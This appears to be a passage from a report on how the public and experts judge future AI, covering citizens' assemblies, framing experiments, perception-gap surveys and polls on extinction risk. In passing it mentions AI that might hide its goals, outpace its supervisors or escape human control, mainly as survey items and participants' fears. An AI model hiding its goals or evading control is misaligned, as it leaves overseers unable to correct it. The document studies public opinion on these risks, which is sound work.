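Such judgements can go out of date within a few years. In 2021–22, Budapest students often assumed that AI would not make real art in the foreseeable future, but few of those interviewed in 2024–25 still did. Measurements of AI performance should be dated for the same reason. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects. Members of a citizens' assembly who heard that figure might have dismissed a world without work as science fiction, but it applied only to the agents available that autumn.

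The Karlsruhe participants may still be right that AI cannot sense a patient's mood. But a government may take two years to carry out a recommendation, so a claim about what AI cannot do now is a poor basis for one.

Objections that don't depend on what AI can do last longer. In O'Keeffe's workshops, a group in Southampton discussed AI in a care home. They saw care as the work of many people, including families, cooks, cleaners and funeral directors, and wanted AI only for tasks such as scheduling and ordering supplies. Even for those tasks, they thought AI worthwhile only if staff could spend the time saved with residents, a condition that robots with better social skills wouldn't meet.

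Other conditions mix lasting reasons with temporary ones. People in Cambridge and Liverpool wanted a human to make the final decision because humans have better judgement, and because someone has to be accountable. If AI becomes better at diagnosis than any doctor, only the need for accountability remains. Some people would then drop the condition. One Cambridge participant, whose specialists were reluctant to operate, would have agreed to surgery "tomorrow" if AI could predict a good result with enough certainty.

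Organisers could separate objections about performance from other objections by asking one extra question: "Suppose AI did this as well as the best human. Would you still object?" The answers would stay useful for much longer than opinions about current systems.

### Combining the three

A capable system can still be unreliable, and more autonomy then lets its errors accumulate. If it gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A person checking the work along the way can catch many of the errors, which is a good argument for the co-pilot.

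But people get worse at checking when the machine is usually right. The Karlsruhe groups worried that drivers would lose the skills they would need if the car failed, and that too much automation would make care staff less observant. A capable but unreliable system therefore makes large accidents more plausible, and human approval may protect against them less than people expect.

Most participants in Cambridge and Liverpool would probably have chosen a reliable system with little autonomy, one that reads scans, sorts evidence and drafts letters while people make the decisions. This could greatly improve public services without bringing either extreme much closer, provided those people are trustworthy.

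In Belfast, one of O'Keeffe's groups had to decide whether the police in Northern Ireland should use facial recognition in public places. Members worried about misuse and discrimination, but they felt unable to introduce the cameras mainly because they distrusted the existing oversight of the police. More accurate cameras would not have solved that. A dictatorship that uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow needs reliable tools and obedient officials, but hardly any autonomous AI.

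Both extreme futures usually involve systems that are highly autonomous, reliable at pursuing their goals and better than people at most tasks. No exercise had participants judge such a system in detail. Participants in the British government's scenario workshops couldn't consider these properties separately, because their handout tied capability to autonomy.

Some of O'Keeffe's participants had such power in mind anyway, though they differed on whether it would help people or subdue them. One person in Belfast called AI "our only saving grace", saying people are too greedy to stop ruining the earth. Another called it "a form of control of the human race". O'Keeffe suggests that enthusiasm for AI can be a sign that people feel badly let down by other people and by public services.

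### Who controls it and who profits

Autonomy, reliability and performance don't determine whom an AI system serves. Participants had a lot to say about that.

In the American vote, oversight, public understanding and governance ranked above every specific risk. Misuse was the highest-ranked risk. "Advanced AI", which included fears of AI taking over, came sixth of the 15 categories, ahead of social and economic effects such as disruption to jobs. The citizens' assemblies and panels, which had to produce practical proposals, had given jobs far more attention than loss of control.

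The ranking has weaknesses. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and few people would vote against good governance in general. The top statement, with a score of 67, combined a wish for people to understand AI fully with a warning about relying on it too much, so voters may have supported it for only one of those ideas. The organisers also removed a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all, because they couldn't act on it, so the vote can't show how many people would have preferred to stop. A demand to regulate AI like nuclear weapons stayed in and was among the three least popular statements, but the vote took place in June 2023, when the systems in use were far less capable.

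People who deliberated gave more detail. Participants in Cambridge and Liverpool had little trust in the national government or the technology industry, so they asked for independent regulators in each sector that would include charities, universities, frontline staff and ordinary citizens. They wanted these regulators to be able to enforce rules, require proof that a use of AI benefits the public, and make clear who is responsible when it goes wrong. They also wanted people to be able to choose a service without AI, and any money that AI saves to go back into public services.

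The Karlsruhe participants also wanted clear liability for accidents and wanted citizens, rather than industry, to benefit from self-driving vehicles. When discussing work, they suggested forming digital cooperatives and giving employees a say in how companies develop technology.

Limits on company power came up in Germany and in all the British discussions about public services and the public good. "It's not the Terminator we should be scared of," said one Cambridge participant, who was more worried about big companies having all the power. But both fears are good reasons to limit company power, because a company that has escaped effective regulation is also more likely to release a dangerous system.

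Many of O'Keeffe's participants saw these limits as preconditions for AI's benefits as well as conditions for accepting it. They described good uses of AI with enthusiasm, then doubted that companies or politicians would ever deliver them. One person in Belfast asked, "Can AI fix any issue if profit is at the heart of it?" If it can't, making the technology better and more reliable won't be enough to bring about the good future. The claim that it can't is factual and may be too pessimistic, since profit-driven companies have produced many useful medicines. But this view explains why people can believe that AI could cure cancer and still expect little good from it.

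Accountability after a mistake is useful for accidents that people survive. The demand from Cambridge and Liverpool that people be able to withdraw an AI system that proves harmful matters more for extreme futures. That demand becomes harder to meet as AI improves. A hospital can easily switch off a tool that takes notes, but a country that has let AI run its power stations and laboratories for 20 years may no longer have enough people who know how to do the work.

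## Experiments on how a scenario is framed

The organisers of all these exercises chose the future that people discussed, and a different choice might have produced different hopes, fears and conditions. Anyone who writes a scenario has to make at least five choices:

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI helps doctors cure dementia | AI helps terrorists engineer a disease |
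| Date | 2030 | 2130 |
| Pace | Jobs disappear over 30 years | Jobs disappear over three years |
| Who suffers | Your daughter can't find a first job | Humanity dies out |
| Action | Companies build the system | Nobody builds it |

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how a scenario is presented rather than by its facts. Suppose a doctor tells some patients that 90 in 100 people survive an operation and tells others that 10 in 100 die. The facts are the same, so if the two groups decide differently, that is a framing effect. Most of the choices in the table change the facts as well. For example, people have good reason to fear job losses over three years more than over 30, because workers would have less time to retrain. Only the choice between describing building a system and describing not building it comes close to keeping the facts the same, because whatever people would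 gain from the system is also what they would give up without it.

### Headlines about catastrophe, present harms and benefits

The best experiments vary the scenario's outcome, and they grew out of a complaint about talk of extinction. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why we shouldn't care about both. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people can care about both in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a study of 10,800 people.

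Three online experiments ran in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a few opening lines. A second group read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

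Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways. They judged whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The catastrophe headlines had these effects:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
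| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

An adjusted p-value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a result that chance is unlikely to explain. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those hypotheses would be expected to pass an unadjusted test.

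An effect of +0.28 would result if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one step on the five-point scale and the rest did not move. The change is modest, but it appeared again in June at almost the same size. Concern about present harms did not fall as a result, and six of the seven estimates for it are positive.

The exception is the May result of −0.42, which falls just short of statistical significance and is the best evidence for distraction in the three experiments. It didn't recur in June. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so they are consistent with a fall of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but not much more. Distraction therefore probably doesn't have a large effect on people's ratings, though it could have a small one.

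The evidence that the headlines raised fear of catastrophe comes entirely from the question about capability, and Hoes and Gilardi themselves suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. Their article gives no effect sizes for the separate questions on the likelihood and impact of catastrophe, or for the headlines about benefits, so it doesn't show whether good news about AI calms people as much as bad news alarms them. A fair test would also need good futures described in as much detail as the bad ones, and such descriptions are scarce.

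One fear could grow without shrinking the other because participants rated each risk on its own scale and did not have to divide a fixed number of points between them. A headline about AI escaping human control also gives readers no reason to think deepfakes are harmless. It might even lower trust in AI companies, which would make both dangers look worse. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats it as a general rule that one worry about AI does not reduce another, and cites the experiments in support.

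But critics who speak of distraction are often thinking of limited resources, such as research money and parliamentary time. A voter might rate deepfakes 8 out of 10 before and after reading about extinction, and still change her mind about which of the two a new law should cover first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was suitably careful in telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

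Participants thought present harms more likely than catastrophe, whether or not they saw the headlines. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if catastrophe includes human extinction. This may be because the scale stops at 10, so a person who gives mass unemployment a 9 can barely show how much worse extinction would be.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Some campaigners think talk of extinction fails because it doesn't move people enough, which is the opposite of the lesson in *Nature*. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared extinction with five other themes in a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025.

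The study used 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. This method forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can rate everything as important.

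Of the six topics, jobs came first and children also scored highly. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but their breakdown ranks it fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

With only three messages per theme, a single message can noticeably change a theme's score. Respondents strongly disliked one mental health message, about AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", which lowered the theme's average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A different message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too, though probably not enough to overtake jobs.

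The authors openly want public pressure for AI regulation. They hope that rules won by campaigns about jobs and children, such as safety tests and independent audits, will also reduce the risk of extinction. They take that risk seriously, so they had no obvious wish for it to come last in the test. But the test also supports a strategy that they defend at length on other grounds, so it would be good for someone with no stake in the strategy to repeat it.

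Jain's poll of American voters showed that what moves people to act is a separate question from what they believe. A father may put the chance of extinction at 20% and still prefer a petition about chatbots for children, because he thinks his representative could do something about the chatbots. Someone else may find a message about jobs compelling without expecting to lose hers. The survey can't distinguish these people from someone who finds the idea of extinction absurd.

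The method doesn't show how many people would act, either. A respondent who would gladly sign a petition on all 18 messages still has to put some of them last. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for a campaign built on jobs, the winning theme. Counting signatures on real petitions would be a better test, because picking a message in a survey requires no commitment.

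Trippenbach and colleagues give three explanations for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger they have never experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these explanations applies to AI. Respondents may instead have found extinction less believable, or thought a petition was too weak a response to it.

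Some people are moved by concerns other than personal harm. In an earlier survey of five countries, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, identified a group it calls World Guardians. They often vote and sign petitions, and they worry about future generations even though they feel their own jobs are fairly safe.

### Building an application or leaving it unbuilt

People who discuss an AI system usually hear what it might do and less often what life would be like if nobody built it. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the United States about both. Participants worked alone online for a median of 25 minutes.

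Each of them thought of tasks for AI and picked the one that they expected it to change most. They then answered questions about that task in a fixed order:

1. What would be the benefits of using AI for it?
2. What harm would follow if someone misused the system, or if it worked badly?
3. What would be the harms, and then the benefits, of banning or never developing it?
4. Should developers build it or not?

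For each benefit or harm, they also rated its size on an eight-point scale.

Most of the applications were mild, such as planning meals, learning a language or diagnosing illness, but participants raised extinction unprompted in 5.8% of the answers about misuse. One participant, who chose protecting countries from nuclear war, thought disaster could follow from not using AI, because people might be unprepared, or from using it, because it might "become its own entity".

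At the end of the survey, 83% said that developers should build the application and 17% that they should not. We can't tell how many people changed their minds along the way, because Mun and colleagues asked for a decision on the application only once. The closest earlier question was whether a much more capable general AI, five to ten years away, should exist at all. The published percentages imply that 24 people approved of that AI but rejected their own application, while 16 did the reverse. These 40 people, about one in seven, needn't have changed their minds, since a person can consistently want powerful AI to exist and not want it to replace office workers.

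Two participants thought of AI that helps disabled people travel, and both saw that disabled people would lose out without it. One opposed building it because human workers would keep their jobs without it. The other supported it and saw only one advantage in a world without it, that the system couldn't malfunction on the road. More generally, people who rejected an application tended to describe something good that would take its place, while supporters tended to see only the absence of a danger.

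The average ratings in *Particip-AI* also suggest a framing effect:

| Kind of application | Benefit of building | Harm of not building | Harm of building | Benefit of not building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps society | 6.57 | 5.14 | 6.51 | 3.32 |
| Helps in personal life | 5.12 | 3.05 | 4.43 | 3.32 |
| Used at work | 4.94 | 3.64 | 5.75 | 4.11 |

If an application would save 1,000 lives, not building it means losing those 1,000 lives, so the first two columns should roughly match. Participants rated the loss from not building it 1.3 to 2.1 points lower than the gain from building it. They also rated the benefit of avoiding harm lower than the harm itself. If people think about a ban on superintelligence in the same way, they might underestimate both the cures it would delay and the catastrophe it could prevent.

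This comparison is only suggestive. The scale for benefits ran from a free meal to stopping a war or curing a disease, while the scale for harms ran from jaywalking to terrorism, so a 5 may not mean the same on both. The questions about not building came last for all participants, when some were probably tired. Mun and colleagues warn that the order and wording could have affected the answers. Giving half the participants the questions in reverse order would have tested the effect of order.

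Mun and colleagues also found that ratings of the harm of not building an application best predicted the final decision, with a coefficient of 0.27, compared with 0.16 for the benefit of building it. They conclude that asking about a world without the application gives deeper insight into people's opinions. They may be right, but the gap between the two coefficients is small enough to be chance. People who had already made up their minds may also have rated the harms to match their decision.

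In a follow-up study, *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people to judge five applications each, such as an AI lawyer or an AI that gives medical advice, and to say what would change their decisions. Participants who wanted developers to build an application completed a sentence about when developers should not build it, and opponents completed one about when they should. Citizens' assemblies could copy this simple way of collecting conditions of acceptance. Participants appealed to rules, such as the belief that some work needs a human, more often when they found an application unacceptable than when they accepted it. A scenario with better results would probably do little to persuade someone who objects on those grounds.

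### Sooner or later, fast or slow

*Particip-AI* also allows a rough comparison of dates, because participants first considered a system much like the chatbots of the time, then one five to ten years away. The later system was also far more capable, with expert knowledge and creative problem-solving. Approval hardly differed, at 86.1% for the present system and 85.4% for the future one, but the suggested uses changed. Artistic uses fell from 13.4% of suggested tasks to 3.4%, while medical uses rose from 4.9% to 10.5% and solving society's problems rose from 0.3% to 8.7%. The later date and the greater capability may both have contributed to this change.

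The same difficulty affects texts that describe a near and dramatic future. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts each read one of four passages, assigned at random. One was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was a magazine article that avoided existential risk. The experiment can show which passage is more persuasive, but it can't isolate the effect of the date because the passages also differ in argument and style.

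The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, varied the pace of change in a workshop in Washington in July 2026. Its *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes the workshop's two futures for 2030, which were based partly on scenarios from the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In the "Slow" future, AI improves at a decreasing rate and mostly affects office work. More people have unstable incomes or too few hours, but unemployment figures aren't alarming enough to force governments to act. In the "Fast" future, AI and robots improve so quickly that jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and most of the gains go to people who own assets. Both futures are bad for many workers, but neither involves anything close to human extinction or general abundance.

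The 46 participants were leaders from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations, so the workshop is not evidence of what lay people think. About a third were affiliated with industry. They worked through both futures in small groups, some focusing on the United States and others on the rest of the world, and then voted on proposals.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* found that some of the participants' preferences differed between the Slow and Fast futures. Participants in the global discussions were more likely to see training as useful mainly in the Slow future, and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the Fast one. Those in the American discussions generally prioritised training in both futures. They also wanted public services that don't depend on having a job, and preferred to expand existing programmes such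 as Medicare because there might be no time to set up new ones in the Fast future.

The Partnership had asked for measures that would be worth starting in 2026 whichever future arrived. That is sensible for planning, but it favours proposals that suit both futures over those that suit only one, so the workshop probably understates how much speed matters. Even after two days on the problem, many of the expert participants worried that their proposals might be too small for the Fast future. A citizens' assembly that hears only about gradual change may therefore well recommend too little for sudden change.

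The two futures also differ in more than speed, since only the Fast one has big advances in robotics. In GO-Science's new scenarios, the fastest progress likewise comes with misaligned AI and neglected safety. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* comes closer to separating these factors, because it varies both whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. An experimenter could randomly assign people to versions of these scenarios to estimate the effects of speed and concentrated power separately.

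### From a few minutes' reading to a discussion

Of these studies with published results, only the headline experiments randomly assigned people to different accounts of the future, so they provide the best evidence that a scenario's content changed people's judgements. The message test randomised which messages each person compared, so no theme ranked higher just because it was shown against weaker messages. But it didn't assign some people to read about extinction and others to read about jobs, then ask both groups the same questions about AI. *Particip-AI* and the Washington workshop took everyone through both versions, so any difference in responses might come from the order or from what people thought the organisers wanted.

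None of these experiments followed the brief reading with a discussion, so nobody knows whether the effects would last through one. That probably depends on how the reading affected people. Headlines may only bring a danger to mind for a few minutes, and that effect should fade once a group has talked about other things. They may also introduce an argument that is new to the reader, such as that a capable system might hide its goals, and its effect can last through a weekend of discussion if other members of the group find no good answer to it.

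Discussion should also reduce differences between people who read different things, because someone who has read about cures can share that information with someone who has read about engineered diseases. This can't happen in a citizens' assembly where everyone receives the same scenario. The British participants who saw five troubled futures had nobody in their group who had seen a good one. A shared scenario may therefore influence a group for longer than a headline would, even if organisers don't notice it.

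Testing this would take a fairly large deliberative poll. Suppose organisers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the headlines' +0.28, and that answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for each version of the scenario:

16 × (1.1 ÷ 0.28)² ≈ 247

Group members influence one another, so the poll would need more people than that. With groups of ten and a modest correlation between members' answers (0.05), the number rises by 45% to about 360 for each version, or 720 for two. No citizens' assembly is that big, but Stanford's 2023 poll on chatbots had more than twice as many participants.

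## Experts and the public on the same questions

Polls of the public are hard to compare with surveys of researchers unless both use the same questions, because wording can change answers. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* largely avoids this problem by giving 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public the same 71 statements about what AI will do within ten years. The statements range from AI being humorous to AI destroying humanity. Participants answered alone, without deliberating.

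A panel company recruited the public sample to match the German population by age, gender, social status and region. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and by writing to people who had recently published AI papers. "Expert" is a generous label, because 62 of the 119 described themselves as well informed or as having basic knowledge. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so the wording was not quite identical.

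The answers are also fairly old. The final version of *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026) came out in April 2026, but *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) dates the survey to early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The ten-year period therefore ends in about 2033.

Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on these scales:

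| Rating | Question | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Will this happen within ten years? | Will not happen – will happen |
| Risk | How risky is it for you personally? | Low – high |
| Benefit | How useful is it? | Useless – useful |
| Value | If it came true, would that be good or bad? | Negative – positive |

A fifth scale measured harm to society, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it rose and fell almost exactly with personal risk.

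Every scale had six steps and no middle option. The researchers converted the averages to a range from −100% to +100%, where zero means the answers balanced out. A likelihood of −20% means people leaned slightly towards "will not happen". It can't be converted to a 40% chance, because these percentages are not probabilities.

With 15 statements per person, about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated each statement. Opinions varied a lot within both groups, so a gap of less than about 25 to 30 points between them on a single statement could easily be chance. The averages across all 71 statements are more dependable:

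| Average of all statements | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2% | 12.7% |
| Risk | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Benefit | 15.3% | −5.2% |
| Value | −4.0% | −19.7% |

The negative averages for value don't mean much, because they depend on how many unpleasant statements the list contained. The gaps between the groups are more informative, though expertise may not explain all of them. The median age was 36.5 among experts and 51 among the public, and in the public sample, older people saw more risk and less benefit. The published figures imply that perceived risk rises by roughly 0.4 points per year of age. If experts' views vary with age in the same way, the age difference would account for about 6 of the 15 points between the groups on risk.

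### AI that can optimise itself

Self-improving AI could bring either extreme future closer, since it might speed up science or outpace the people supervising it. Both groups thought AI would probably be able to optimise itself within ten years, but the experts thought this would be good (29.0%) and the public thought it would be slightly bad (−9.5%).

| "Can optimize itself" | Experts | Public | Gap |
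|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 58.0% | 45.0% | 13.0 |
| Risk | 30.4% | 43.0% | 12.6 |
| Benefit | 58.0% | 11.6% | 46.4 |
| Value | 29.0% | −9.5% | 38.5 |

The two groups differ far more on benefit than on risk. To see how much each contributes to the gap in value, we can use the weights that the researchers estimated from all 71 statements and both groups. On average, a statement with one more point of benefit had 0.774 points more value, and a statement with one more point of risk had 0.488 points less. For self-optimising AI, this gives

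benefit: 46.4 × 0.774 ≈ 36 points

risk: 12.6 × 0.488 ≈ 6 points

Together they come to 42 points, close to the actual gap of 38.5, and benefit makes up about 85% of the total. Convincing the public that self-optimising AI is as safe as experts believe would therefore close only a small part of the gap. Most of it would remain until people also saw what such AI was good for. (This assumes that the ratings of risk and benefit cause the rating of value. Some people probably start with a general feeling about AI and fill in all three ratings to match.)

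The groups may also have interpreted the phrase "can optimize itself" differently. An AI researcher could take it to mean the ordinary training of a model, which adjusts its own settings to reduce its errors. Someone who knows AI mainly from films might picture a machine that redesigns itself until nobody understands it. A member of a citizens' assembly could ask which meaning the organisers intended, but the survey respondents had to guess.

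### How much risk counts

The researchers compared people as well as statements. They averaged each person's ratings and tested how well that person's views of risk and benefit predicted the value they gave AI overall.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Change in value per point of risk | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Change in value per point of benefit | +0.623 | +0.703 |
| Variation in value that risk and benefit explain | 55% | 82% |

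Experts gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks when judging AI, and the public gave them about twice as much. The researchers conclude that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does. Experts who saw AI as riskier than their colleagues did were only slightly more negative about it.

But when the researchers compared statements, each additional point of risk lowered the value by 0.483 points among experts and 0.504 among the public, which is practically the same. So the experts' general enthusiasm for AI has little to do with how risky they think it is, but they lower their ratings of particularly risky uses about as much as the public does.

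The public's ratings of risk and benefit were also more strongly correlated than the experts' (−0.64 compared with −0.30). In both groups, people who saw AI as riskier tended to see it as less useful. Petrova calls this the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that useful things are safe and dangerous things are useless. It works poorly for extreme AI futures, because high performance makes both the best and the worst of them more plausible. People who use it will find it hard to weigh the best future against the worst, since accepting that AI is dangerous makes its benefits seem smaller.

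### Losing control

On loss of control, the two groups disagreed about the facts much more than about values. These are the ratings of the most extreme bad futures on the list, with AI misuse by criminals for comparison:

| In ten years, AI … | | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | Experts | −24.2% | 43.9% | −33.3% | −50.8% |
| | Public | 18.1% | 57.2% | −23.8% | −45.8% |
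| considers humans as a threat | Experts | −46.7% | 23.3% | −61.4% | −78.3% |
| | Public | −11.6% | 39.3% | −30.1% | −42.8% |
| destroys humanity | Experts | −76.0% | 30.7% | −76.0% | −80.8% |
| | Public | −19.8% | 42.3% | −29.4% | −43.4% |
| is misused by criminals | Experts | 90.5% | 77.8% | −61.9% | −92.1% |
| | Public | 67.7% | 68.4% | −27.0% | −66.1% |

The public leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI within ten years, while the experts leaned the other way. Both thought it would be bad, and the 5-point gap between their value ratings could easily be due to chance. The two groups would therefore have to debate mostly whether uncontrollable AI will happen, but mostly whether self-optimising AI is useful.

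On average, the public rated AI destroying humanity as slightly less bad than AI deciding on hiring, promotions and dismissals (−45.5%), and much less bad than criminal misuse. The study's text describes the public as more negative than experts about AI destroying humanity, but its table shows that experts were more negative. Both groups also rated the personal risk from AI destroying humanity as lower than the risk from criminal misuse, even though the former would kill them. They probably factored in how unlikely they thought it was.

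Few people would stand by these rankings after a minute's thought, but the survey gave them little reason to think that long. The median member of the public finished in 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings, even if the questions about age, education and personality took no time. Some may have ticked boxes almost at random, despite the researchers' checks for inattention. If a third of respondents did so, a true average of −65% would appear as about −43%.

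Careless answers pull every average towards zero, which could also explain why the public's averages were closer to the middle than the experts' at both ends of the table. The public thought criminal misuse less likely than the experts did, and the destruction of humanity more likely. The experts' wider range may well reflect a more differentiated view, as the researchers conclude, but careless answers from the public would produce the same contrast. Carelessness can't explain the public's 18.1% for loss of control, however. Random answers can bring a negative average closer to zero but can't make it positive, so the public really did expect this outcome when the experts did not.

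The ratings of good futures have a similar problem. The public rated AI increasing many people's wealth as slightly bad (−9.5%), and AI creating many jobs as only a little better (−4.9%). Respondents were supposed to assume that each development had come true, but many seem to have rated how they felt about AI, or how little they believed the statement. The experts, who rated greater wealth at 38.9% and more jobs at 44.0%, either followed the instruction better or liked AI more. Ratings of a one-line statement are therefore weak evidence of whether people would welcome general abundance.

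Answers to a separate question in the same survey are closer to what people say when they have time to talk. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked the German public what the main aim of AI governance should be. Human control and supervision came first with 45.3%, followed by transparency (13.0%) and data protection (11.7%). Only 4.7% chose robustness and security, the closest option to reliability. People could pick only one aim, so this doesn't show that they are indifferent to unreliable AI. Participants in discussions about public services had also put human decisions first.

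### Where experts and the public agree

Despite these gaps, experts and the public ranked the 71 futures in a similar order, though they agreed more about how good the futures were than about how likely they were. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.86 for value and 0.73 for likelihood, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the pattern.

Experts and the public both wanted AI to improve health and make medical diagnoses, although the experts were much keener. Both groups expected AI to divide society (43.8% among experts and 42.4% among the public) and to supervise people's private lives (61.1% and 55.6%), and both disliked these prospects. They also expected AI to destroy many jobs. The public thought this would be bad (−33.5%), while the experts were close to neutral (2.9%), perhaps because they were thinking of dull jobs or didn't expect to lose their own. The two groups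 could therefore support opposite policies even if both expected mass unemployment.

Petrova's summary of the published article describes two clusters of statements. One covers supportive systems, such as health monitoring, which both groups generally approved of. The other covers autonomous systems that make political decisions or determine warfare. Experts recognised the second cluster too, but the public was quicker to treat everything in it as a severe threat. This matches the preference for a "co-pilot" in Cambridge and Liverpool.

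American surveys from 2024 found a similar gap in optimism. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues report that 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of American adults. A third of the adults weren't sure. Among experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. Experts' careers often depend on AI, so some of them were probably right that it would benefit them, but this isn't evidence that the public was wrong about its own prospects.

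### Putting a number on extinction

The German scales can't show whether someone thinks extinction has a 1% chance or a 20% chance. The largest survey to ask AI researchers for a probability is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which collected answers from 2,778 of them in autumn 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, so its results may not reflect their current views. Only 15% of those contacted took part. That is normal for a large expert survey, but unusually worried or enthusiastic people may be overrepresented.

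Each researcher saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| What could cause it | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

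The median answer to the third question was twice as high as the median answer to the first, when it should have been lower. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could wipe out humanity, since people could also use an obedient system to do it, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Different researchers answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The medians were the same in 2022. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. Experts who estimate probabilities for a living might have avoided this mistake, but these were specialists in building AI and, according to the survey's report, had no unusual skill at forecasting.

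Researchers were just as sensitive to wording when they estimated dates. Some estimated how many years it would take for the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task to reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated the chance for particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. The combined date was 2047 when the question was about automating all tasks and 2116 when it was about automating all occupations, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

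In the same survey, about 55% of the researchers said that concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, to a large extent or almost entirely. But 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. So at least some of them must have thought that other people's concerns rest largely on misunderstandings while also seeing a serious risk themselves. These views are consistent if they believe that people worry about the wrong things, such as robots that become evil, and that the real dangers are less like those in films.

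The researchers also disagreed with each other about speed, much more than the American public does. Asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. Most American adults in the AP-NORC poll of October 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly. The three years between the surveys probably explain some of this difference, but hardly all of it.

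### A median of 15% and a favourite answer of 1%

The American public has given higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the researchers did. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction before 2100, the median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

Both figures can be true because low estimates bunch together and high ones spread out. Suppose eleven people answer as follows:

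1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, **15%**, 20%, 30%, 50%, 50%, 80%

The most common of the eleven answers is 1%, which three people gave. The median is 15% and the mean is about 24%. Someone who thinks the idea is silly has few round numbers to choose from, while someone who takes it seriously can pick 10%, 20%, 30% or higher. Some people who say 50% may only mean that they don't know.

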